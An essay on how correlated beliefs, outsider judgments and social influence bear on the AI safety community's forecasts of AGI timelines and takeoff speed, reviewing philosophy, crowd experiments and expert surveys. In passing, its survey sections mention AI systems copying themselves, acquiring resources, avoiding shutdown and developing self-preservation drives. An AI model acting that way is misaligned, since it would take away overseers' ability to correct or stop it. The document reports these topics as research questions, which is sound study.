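In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is further evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Followers who would accept anything are equally likely to agree either way, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

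In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey replies that people who rely on someone else's word are rarely so passive. They can assess whether the source is reliable, watch for signs of error and take responsibility for what they believe. Suppose a follower accepts 90% of a leader's true claims and 60% of the false ones. The follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5. Agreement from twenty such followers would multiply them by more than 3,000, if each checked the claim independently.

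The argument depends mostly on that proviso. If all twenty followers check the leader's claims against the same few essays, they will miss the same mistakes, and their agreement may be worth little more than one follower's. Goldman can accept that followers who check add something, since they meet his own condition. The remaining dispute is largely about how carefully real followers check and how similar their checks are.

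Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), proposes a test that covers both kinds of follower. He asks whether we should have expected, in advance, that these people would reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone. They may still be right. Two flawless calculators, for example, are certain to agree, so the second adds no evidence to the first.

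By this test, someone who joined the AI safety community because they already expected a fast takeoff adds little to the case for one, while someone who set out to refute the idea and ended up convinced adds more. Dissent can be especially informative. Suppose 95% of members would believe in a fast takeoff if one were coming, and 90% would believe in it even if one weren't. One member's belief then multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by only 1.06, whereas one member's disbelief halves them.

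### Shared evidence and shared error

The community's most natural reply is that its members agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. The reply is partly right, in that similar beliefs don't prove correlated errors.

Experts in many fields agree closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgments in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But judgments can correlate because they all track the truth, even if the experts' errors are independent. If the quantity they are estimating varies from case to case with a variance of 4, and each expert makes an independent error with a variance of 1, their judgments will have a correlation of 0.8.

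Even that calculation can't be done for a single question such as takeoff. The truth is the same for everyone, so a narrow spread of opinion shows only that private errors are small.

A group with a high ρ can still be accurate. Physicists who quote the mass of the electron all rely on the same few measurements, so they share almost all of their error, but that error is tiny. Their lack of independence is no reason to give much weight to an outsider's guess.

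So the reply may successfully defend the belief, but it doesn't restore the value of counting how many people hold it. If the shared evidence is good, one careful person who has studied it is nearly as good a guide as a hundred. The case for a fast takeoff then depends on the evidence itself, including the disputed estimates of how quickly AI research gets more from the same computing power.

Having several arguments for a conclusion may also help less than it seems to. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts combine pieces of evidence, called cues, and the correlation between the cues is central to how closely the experts agree. If two otherwise reliable experts each look at a single, different cue, their judgments are exactly as correlated as the two cues. Two arguments for a fast takeoff that start from the same estimate of software progress are therefore not fully independent, even if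 different people make them.

### What an outsider is worth

Suppose a hundred insiders with ρ = 0.5 and one outsider each estimate the value of a drastic step. The outsider is as accurate as any insider, and their error is independent of the insiders' errors. The most accurate way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. The insiders' average has an error variance of 0.505 and the outsider's estimate has an error variance of 1, so the outsider should get 1/(1 + 1.98), or about 34%, of the total weight. Each insider gets about 0.66%, so the outsider counts for about 50 times as much as an insider.

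Weighting the estimates properly can reverse a decision. If 100 insiders' estimates average +0.5 and one outsider's is −1.5, the simple average is +0.48, which favours the step, but the properly weighted average is −0.17, which counts against it.

The outsider's advantage comes entirely from making different mistakes from the insiders. Adding this one outsider lowers the error variance from 0.505 to 0.34, whereas adding any number of further insiders would lower it only to 0.5. Broomell and Budescu report a similar finding by Robin Hogarth from 1978, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than adding the most accurate individuals.

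The result depends on several conditions, and real outsiders may not meet them:

- **Competence.** If the outsider's standard error is twice an insider's, their weight falls to 11%. That is still about 13 times the weight of one insider. The standard error would have to be about seven times an insider's before the outsider deserved as little weight as a single insider.
- **No bias.** An outsider may lean in one direction by an unknown amount. If that lean is typically about as large as an insider's whole error, it doubles the outsider's variance and cuts their weight to 20%.
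- **Separate errors.** An outsider who learned about AI from the same sources as the insiders will share some of their error, and one who shares as much of it as the insiders do is simply another insider.

Partial overlap is probably the usual case. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of a panel of 21 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If those figures applied to people's estimates, one outsider's estimate should get about 23% of the total weight when combined with the estimates of a hundred insiders.

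The outsider's weight also depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.2, which is within the range for ordinary forecasting questions, the fully independent outsider would get 17% of the weight. We would need to check the record of the people who actually doubt a fast takeoff to know whether they have been good judges of AI, because the arithmetic can't show this.

Outsiders may share an error of their own, perhaps assuming that the next decade will resemble the last. If a hundred outsiders also have ρ = 0.5, they too are worth about two independent judges. The two groups together are then worth about four, and each deserves half the weight. A single outsider would already get a third of the weight, so adding the other 99 raises the outsiders' share only to a half. Consulting people from several backgrounds, such as chip engineers and economists who study growth, would be more useful than collecting many opinions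 from one.

### What insiders can learn from each other

Insiders can still correct each other's private errors. Suppose one insider estimates a step's value at +1.5 and the other 99 average −0.5. All 100 estimates contain the shared error, so it cancels out when the insider compares them. The gap of 2 must therefore come almost entirely from the insider's own private error, because the others' private errors mostly cancel in their average. The insider should lower the estimate to about −0.5 and not take the step.

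If the other 99 also average +1.5, the insider learns that their own private error is small, but the shared error could still be any size. So in a unilateralist situation, disagreement from other insiders is a strong reason to hold back, but their agreement is only a weak reason to go ahead.

The gap may instead exist because the insider knows something the others don't. The insider can often check this by telling them and seeing whether they change their minds.

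### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among those able to take the action. The result in effect follows the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic member can't decide the outcome. But voting does little to correct a bias that most of the voters share.

Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether more people should vote, but they don't settle the question. One epistemic argument for widening the vote is that it should include everyone competent to evaluate the proposed step. A moral argument is that it may seem wrong to count only three votes if two of the three people able to take the step favour it but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it.

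There are also reasons to limit who votes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation constrain the others when it accepts no constraint itself, and excluding it would give it a reason to cooperate. They add that the actors able to take a step are often easy to identify.

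Shared error strengthens the epistemic argument for a wider vote, but adding voters isn't enough. One outsider's vote among 101 equal votes will almost never change the result, even though the earlier calculation gives that outsider a third of the weight. It would be better to ask insiders and outsiders separately and then combine the two answers.

For example, the insiders and a second group might both be very large, each with ρ = 0.5, and the errors shared within one group might be independent of those shared within the other. The insiders' majority alone would then approve a step worth −1 about 8% of the time. Requiring both majorities to approve would reduce that to 0.6%, but would also block a step worth +1 about 15% of the time. Averaging the two groups' estimates instead would make each kind of error 2.3% of the time. Averaging is therefore better unless a bad step would do much more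 harm than a missed good one.

The most serious objection is that outsiders lack relevant information. Someone who has never worked with frontier AI systems, or has read none of the arguments about takeoff, may be a poor judge of a step that depends on that experience or reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general trade-off in which adding less competent voters lowers a group's average competence, but the larger group is better at outvoting individual errors, and either effect can be stronger.

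If outsiders are merely less accurate than insiders, it is enough to give their judgments less weight, though the calculation above suggests that a competent outsider should still get some. But outsiders may all lack the same crucial fact. In that case, their shared ignorance is a common cause of error, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement among insiders.

Briefing outsiders would give them the community's evidence, but it can also pass on the community's error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, deliberation gives each person a wider range of sources while making people's sources more alike. It would therefore help to ask outsiders for an estimate before they hear the community's conclusions, then give them the underlying data and ask again. A large change after they see the data would suggest that they had lacked information. If they change their minds only after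 hearing the community's interpretation, it is harder to tell whether they have corrected a mistake or adopted the community's.

Imagining a vote when nobody can hold a real one is a weak safeguard against a shared error. Insiders have to guess how outsiders would vote, and may assume that anyone who understood the situation would agree with them. Even a short conversation with one real outsider avoids that problem.

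## Experiments on groups whose members influence one another

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in the debate about takeoff, researchers know the right answer. They can let people influence one another and then measure whether the group's answers become more accurate or only more similar.

### Information cascades

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how rational people can go wrong by copying each other. In their models, people decide in turn. Each has a private clue and sees what earlier people chose, but not the clues they had.

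Suppose urn A holds two light balls and one dark, and urn B holds two dark and one light. The experimenter picks an urn at random. Each person privately draws a ball, puts it back and announces which urn they think it is. Say the urn is A, but the first two people both happen to draw dark balls:

| Person | Own draw | Evidence they can work out | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | 1 dark | B |
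| 2 | Dark | 2 dark | B |
| 3 | Light | 2 dark, 1 light | B |
| 4 | Light | 2 dark, 1 light | B |

Person 3 is right to announce B despite their own ball, since their evidence as a whole favours B. But they would have announced B whatever they drew, so person 4 learns nothing from their announcement and is in the same position, as is everyone who follows. A hundred people could therefore announce B based on only two balls, which economists call an information cascade.

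The first two draws both mislead with probability 1/9 and are both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first, assuming that people follow their own draw when the evidence is balanced. A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong urn 20% of the time. That is better than one person alone, who is wrong a third of the time, but only about as good as a majority vote among five people who keep their draws private until they vote. If a hundred people wrote down their draws before hearing from anyone else, the majority would almost never be wrong.

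Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in 1997 with groups of six people, who were paid for correct answers. Cascades formed in about three quarters of the rounds in which the draws allowed one, and some cascades led people to choose the wrong urn.

People are probably less deferential than the theory assumes, though. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants guessed how accurate earlier participants had been. Their first guesses averaged 56.7% for those with a small incentive to be right and 60.4% for those with a large one, and both averages were too low. This fits a well-documented tendency to give other people's information too little weight. The tendency hurts the individual but helps the group, because someone who follows their own clue reveals it to everyone else.

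Cascades are also fragile. If someone shows the whole line a single light ball, the next person's own draw matters again. A cascade needs people to see conclusions without reasons, and the AI safety community publishes its reasons at length, so a pure cascade about takeoff seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine a partial one, in which someone who hasn't worked through the estimates of software progress moves towards believing in a fast takeoff because better-informed people have, and others then count that person's view as one more informed opinion.

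### Seeing other people's estimates

Most beliefs about takeoff are matters of degree, so experiments with numerical estimates are a closer match. The best-known is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and gave five estimates in a row for each question. On two questions they saw no one else's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreement.

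When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Ideally, six of twelve estimates fall on each side of the truth. Under social influence, the smaller side had about one fewer than in the control condition. The range therefore became a worse guide to the truth for an onlooker, while the students became more confident than those in the control condition.

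That extra confidence was partly justified. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, members are more accurate on average. But it would be a mistake to treat their new agreement as further evidence that the group is right.

Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported the opposite result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,040 people online for networks of 40, and another 320 who worked alone as controls. Participants looked at pictures and estimated things like the calories in a meal, the coins in a bowl or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. After a first private answer, people in the networks had two rounds in which they saw their neighbours' average answer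 and could revise their own. In half of the networks, everyone had four neighbours. The other half were stars, in which one central person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer.

The table gives the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of the first answers:

| Condition | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Network without a centre | 0.70 | 0.62 |
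| Star, centre on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In groups without a centre, error fell in 12 of 13 trials. This seems to be because people further from the truth revised their estimates more than people closer to it, even when their neighbours disagreed with them by the same amount. The average therefore moved towards the estimates of the more accurate members.

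The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because collective error fell slightly in Zurich too. The shape of the network can't explain the difference between them, since the Zurich groups had no centre either. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall in error to the questions they happened to ask. Most guesses were too low, but a few wild ones made the average far too high (838 murders, when the true figure was 198), so showing people the average pulled their guesses up towards the truth. The study also had only twelve groups, so it could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one Becker and colleagues found.

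In both experiments the spread of opinion shrank much more than the shared error did. In the networks without a centre, the standard deviation fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error of the average fell by only 11%. If five people from such a network could each act alone, and their estimates were roughly normally distributed, the most optimistic would be about 1.1 units above the group's average before any contact and about 0.6 afterwards. Influence would therefore reduce the curse. But a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the shared part of the squared error, which a vote among the members can't remove, rose from about a third to more than half.

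### When one person has most of the influence

In the star networks, whether the group's average moved towards the truth depended on which side of that average the central person's estimate fell. The central person pulled the group towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27. Nobody could have picked a better central person in advance, because people's accuracy on one kind of question had almost no correlation (0.03 to 0.04) with their accuracy on another. The central people's own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because they were the only ones who heard from everybody.

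A centre is sometimes an advantage, however. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Influence concentrated in a few people reduced error when the first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, and increased it when they didn't. Imagine that five people guess 100, 120, 150, 200 and 5,000, and the truth is 180. Their average is 1,114, and any of the first four would be a better guide than that. A centre chosen at random is unlikely to be the person who guessed 5,000. (Taking the median, 150, would solve the problem without a centre.)

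Forecasts of how many years something will take can easily have a tail like this, but probabilities can't because they stop at 100%. This argument for a centre is therefore weaker for the probability of an imminent takeoff, which is the number that matters most in a decision to act.

The AI safety community has a few widely read forecasters, so it looks more like the star than the network of equals. It isn't a pure star, since it has several centres and readers argue with each other, though the six forecasters at the AI Futures Project all shortened their timelines mainly because of one report. The community also doesn't choose its centres at random. It should do better than the stars did if it listens to people who have forecast AI well before, particularly as skill at forecasting AI may carry over from one question to the next, unlike skill at counting candies. It may do no better, or worse,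 if it listens to whoever writes most vividly.

### Discussion, Delphi and private first estimates

People who exchange reasons may correct errors that people who exchange only numbers can't see. Recent experiments support this. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models estimated how many plastic discs were in a glass jar from 14 photographs, each showing between 38 and 589 discs. Seeing other models' numbers made the estimates somewhat more accurate, and discussion made them more accurate still. The paper reports that this mirrors results with human groups.

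How well a group does also depends on what its members discuss. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people in which groups told to break a problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their initial guesses. In a further experiment with 160 people, the method helped more when people used it together than alone. For takeoff, this suggests that a group should argue about the inputs, such as how far research labour can replace computing power, before anyone announces a probability. This would help less if everyone used the same breakdown and it left something out.

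The Delphi method is an older attempt to get the benefits of exchange without the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again, and the organiser takes the mean or median of the final round. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which summaries of either answers or arguments improved accuracy, and calls the Zurich result surprising for that reason. The form of the feedback may not matter much. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that groups improved by similar amounts whether people saw every estimate or only the average. Burton (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, used an algorithm to change who could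 see whose estimates during the task, though only as a proof of concept.

The best format depends on the question. Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as a centralised network, because talkative, persuasive or stubborn people gain influence, and Delphi as a more equal one. On their account, which works better depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so an organiser needs a record of those estimates to choose between the two formats.

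Recording private estimates before discussion takes little effort. It also preserves the original spread of opinion, so observers can't mistake later convergence for agreement that was there from the start. It would probably help less with beliefs about takeoff than it does in the experiments, where participants had never discussed the question before giving a first answer. Members who have read the same forums for years have already been exposed to one another's views.

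### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The experiments so far use questions with known answers, which participants often learn within minutes, while beliefs about advanced AI get no such check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project on AI risk itself, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

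The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither side changed its views much. At the end, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

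Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

This result counts against the idea that either side simply hadn't heard the other's case. It doesn't show which side was wrong, and the members of each side could share an error. The sceptics also had a common background, in forecasting from how often things have happened before. Because the project involved 22 people selected for their disagreement, it can't show how a typical member of either group would respond. But it does suggest that briefing outsiders will not reliably produce agreement, and people who wait for insiders and outsiders to converge before making a decision may wait a very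 long time.

### Experiments on the curse itself

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 people, in which any one member of a group could impose an outcome on the rest. Nobody in the studies above could do this. Everyone had the same goal but different information. Policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money.

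People imposed decisions on the group too often. They tended to act whenever their own information made a step look slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from steps that looked worthwhile. The tendency to act was usually stronger, though this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

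In one of the games, players barely adjusted for the size of their group. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer model of the game. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless somebody insists on B. Each player gets a private clue pointing to one of the boxes, along with the probability that the clue is right, anywhere from 51% to 100%. In Baldava's approximation of the data, players with a small prize at stake insisted on B when a clue for it was at least 76% reliable in a group of three, and 77% in a group of fifty. The best threshold is about 75% for a group of three and 97% for a group of fifty, so the players were about right in the small group but insisted on B too readily in the large one. If all fifty used a threshold of 77%, they would open B about 93% of the time when the prize was in A. At 97%, they would do so about 5% of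 the time.

The clues in this game are independent, so it tests the standard curse and not the version with a shared error. A direct test of the shared-error version would give every player the same, possibly misleading hint, then add private clues and let any one player act. No published experiment seems to have done this. It could show whether people become more careful when they realise that everyone has had the same hint, or whether the agreement reassures them and makes them feel less alone in their responsibility, which would weaken the one restraint that Lewis and colleagues found.

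## Surveys of timeline and takeoff beliefs inside and outside the community

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and let the organisers publish their answers. One question was when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of the respondents, 73% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035.

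The attendees agreed much less about the danger. Their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Some of this disagreement may be verbal, since respondents had different ideas of what counts as losing power. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. When a decision depends on both timing and danger, these people could share an error about timing and still make large errors about danger that differ from person to person.

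Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk that AI with the wrong goals takes over, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

### The dispute over who answered

When the organisers published the results, a commenter complained of an "echo chamber" effect. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that the leaders of AI safety agreed. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

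One organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that some attendees had read the memos before answering. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and this organiser, who did not have the full data, thought many people had probably answered before reading any.

The complaint about the memos was mainly about priorities. Several memos argued for more work on the risk that a group of people uses AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. A few days' reading probably had much less effect on attendees' estimates of when AGI will arrive, since most of them must have been thinking about that for years. But the complaint about invitations fully applies to these estimates. As another commenter pointed out, someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to become a leader in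 AI safety.

A third commenter listed five clusters that care about existential risk but fall outside the Summit's main cluster: the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, researchers who treat safety as a social and political problem, and the people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each cluster's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score on that. Including more of these people would probably have widened the range of dates, though not necessarily towards later dates.

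### Outside the community

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers the closest outside comparison. It reports answers that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave in April and May 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, so the dates they forecast are now mainly of historical interest.

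| Group | Milestone | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | AI could do over 90% of jobs better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
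| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The 17-year gap between the Summit attendees and the panel's experts is hard to interpret because the milestones differ. The panel's milestone is easier to reach in that it leaves out physical work, which several Summit respondents said had pushed their dates later. But it also requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which makes it harder.

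The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance that it has arrived reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That level is halfway between the experts' median (2050) and upper quartile (2065), which puts the 50% date in the late 2050s.

However, the panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so anyone who expected colleagues to be slow to admit it would give a later year than they would for AGI itself. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report of the panel's early results after critics pointed out that it had presented predictions about what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities.

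The Summit's range of 2031 to 2036 describes how far people's central estimates differ, while the panel's range of 2039 to 2065 describes how uncertain a typical expert is, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. A fairer comparison uses the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI. The median was 2030 at the Summit and 2039 for the panel's experts, a gap of nine years.

The 2023 survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks, but researchers' dates for the two were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues also asked about tasks in two ways. Researchers who gave a probability for each of several years put even odds 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put them 17 years away. That difference is as large as the gap between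 the Summit and the panel. The Summit survey asked for years, the format in which researchers gave earlier dates.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats these framing effects as a sign that most AI experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive, and as a reason for forecasters to form their own views. This is a fair criticism of the researchers' AGI dates, but nobody seems to have asked insiders the same question worded two ways, so we don't know how much steadier their answers would be.

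### Beliefs that come in packages

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two thirds of them academics and 9% safety researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving AI. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

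The table gives average agreement by group, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
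| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' answers differ considerably from those of the other respondents on every statement except the last. However, all their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. The response rate was only about 10%.

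Clusters like these matter because a decision usually depends on several beliefs at once. Suppose an act is justified only if takeoff is imminent and the resulting AI would be uncontrollable. If the right probability for each is 20% and the two are independent, the chance of both is 4%. Someone who has adopted the whole cluster and puts each at 50% will get 25%, more than six times too high, although neither estimate looks extreme on its own.

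Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Of the respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

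The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one randomly chosen passage: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and responses differed little between passages. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of how years in a community might change people's views.

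Interviews suggest that views on takeoff may differ more between AI companies and academia than between the AI safety community and outsiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants said colleagues at similar institutions tended to share their views. The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously, since some had published on it and ten were recruited through personal networks or a safety research programme.

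The interviews also give a reason to choose outsiders carefully. One professor described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", and a student warned that anyone who raises the subject there risks being taken for a crackpot. Academics who doubt a fast takeoff may therefore share a source of error too. Company researchers see the technology first-hand, but sceptical interviewees noted that the companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

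### What insiders think other insiders believe

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own views and the views they expected their community to hold. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most didn't expect AGI within five years but predicted that others in their community generally did.

This matters for the imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggest as a safeguard for people who can't consult each other. A researcher might be considering a drastic step that makes sense only if AGI is less than five years away. If the researcher wrongly believes that most colleagues expect AGI that soon, the imagined vote will approve a step that a real vote would reject, even though the typical member's own timeline is moderate.

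The mistake can also go the other way. The researchers expected their community to regard safety research and work that makes AI more capable as incompatible, but most members disagreed. A researcher who imagines how colleagues would vote might therefore decide against a project they would have welcomed. The researchers were very accurate, however, about which research directions their colleagues found promising. They may judge each other better on subjects they discuss at work than on subjects where a few outspoken people dominate the discussion.

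The sample may not be representative, because AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey because it was too long, suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. If the sample was still too junior, the predictions might have been less wrong than they looked, since the missing senior researchers might have had shorter timelines. The answers also date from 2024, and expectations have changed a lot since. An anonymous poll would easily reveal mistaken predictions of this kind, and AE Studio recommends running one regularly.

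### Surveys of takeoff speed

All the dates so far concern timelines. The Summit survey had no question about how quickly AI would improve after AGI, and few surveys do. The largest source is again Grace and colleagues, who asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Development | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
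| AI is vastly better than humans at every profession | 10% | 60% |

These are medians. The second row is close to the usual meaning of takeoff, so in 2023 the typical AI researcher gave a fast takeoff about a 10% chance. But the researchers also read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The longer period may explain part of this difference, and reading the argument may explain some of the rest. People can evidently change their timelines a lot without changing their views on takeoff. The two-year medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of human-level AI moved 14 years closer over that time.

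METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

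The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. In the earlier formula for the value of a drastic act, the two groups differed less about p, the probability of the event, than about the stakes if it happened. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

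A later wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in November and December 2025, was meant to investigate how automated AI research might cause an explosion in capabilities. But the findings highlighted in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are mostly indirect. They concern scores on a coding test, junior hiring, company valuations and data centre construction.

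The most explicit figures from inside the community come from a few named forecasters. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do all of a leading company's coding to superintelligence, meaning AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over a typical professional. He gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. His model had produced 26% and 43%, and he raised both figures partly because the model leaves out automated chip production. The period starts before AI matches human experts at everything, so his probabilities for takeoff in the usual sense would be higher. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on the *AI 2027* scenario, trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines and called the whole phenomenon "very poorly understood".

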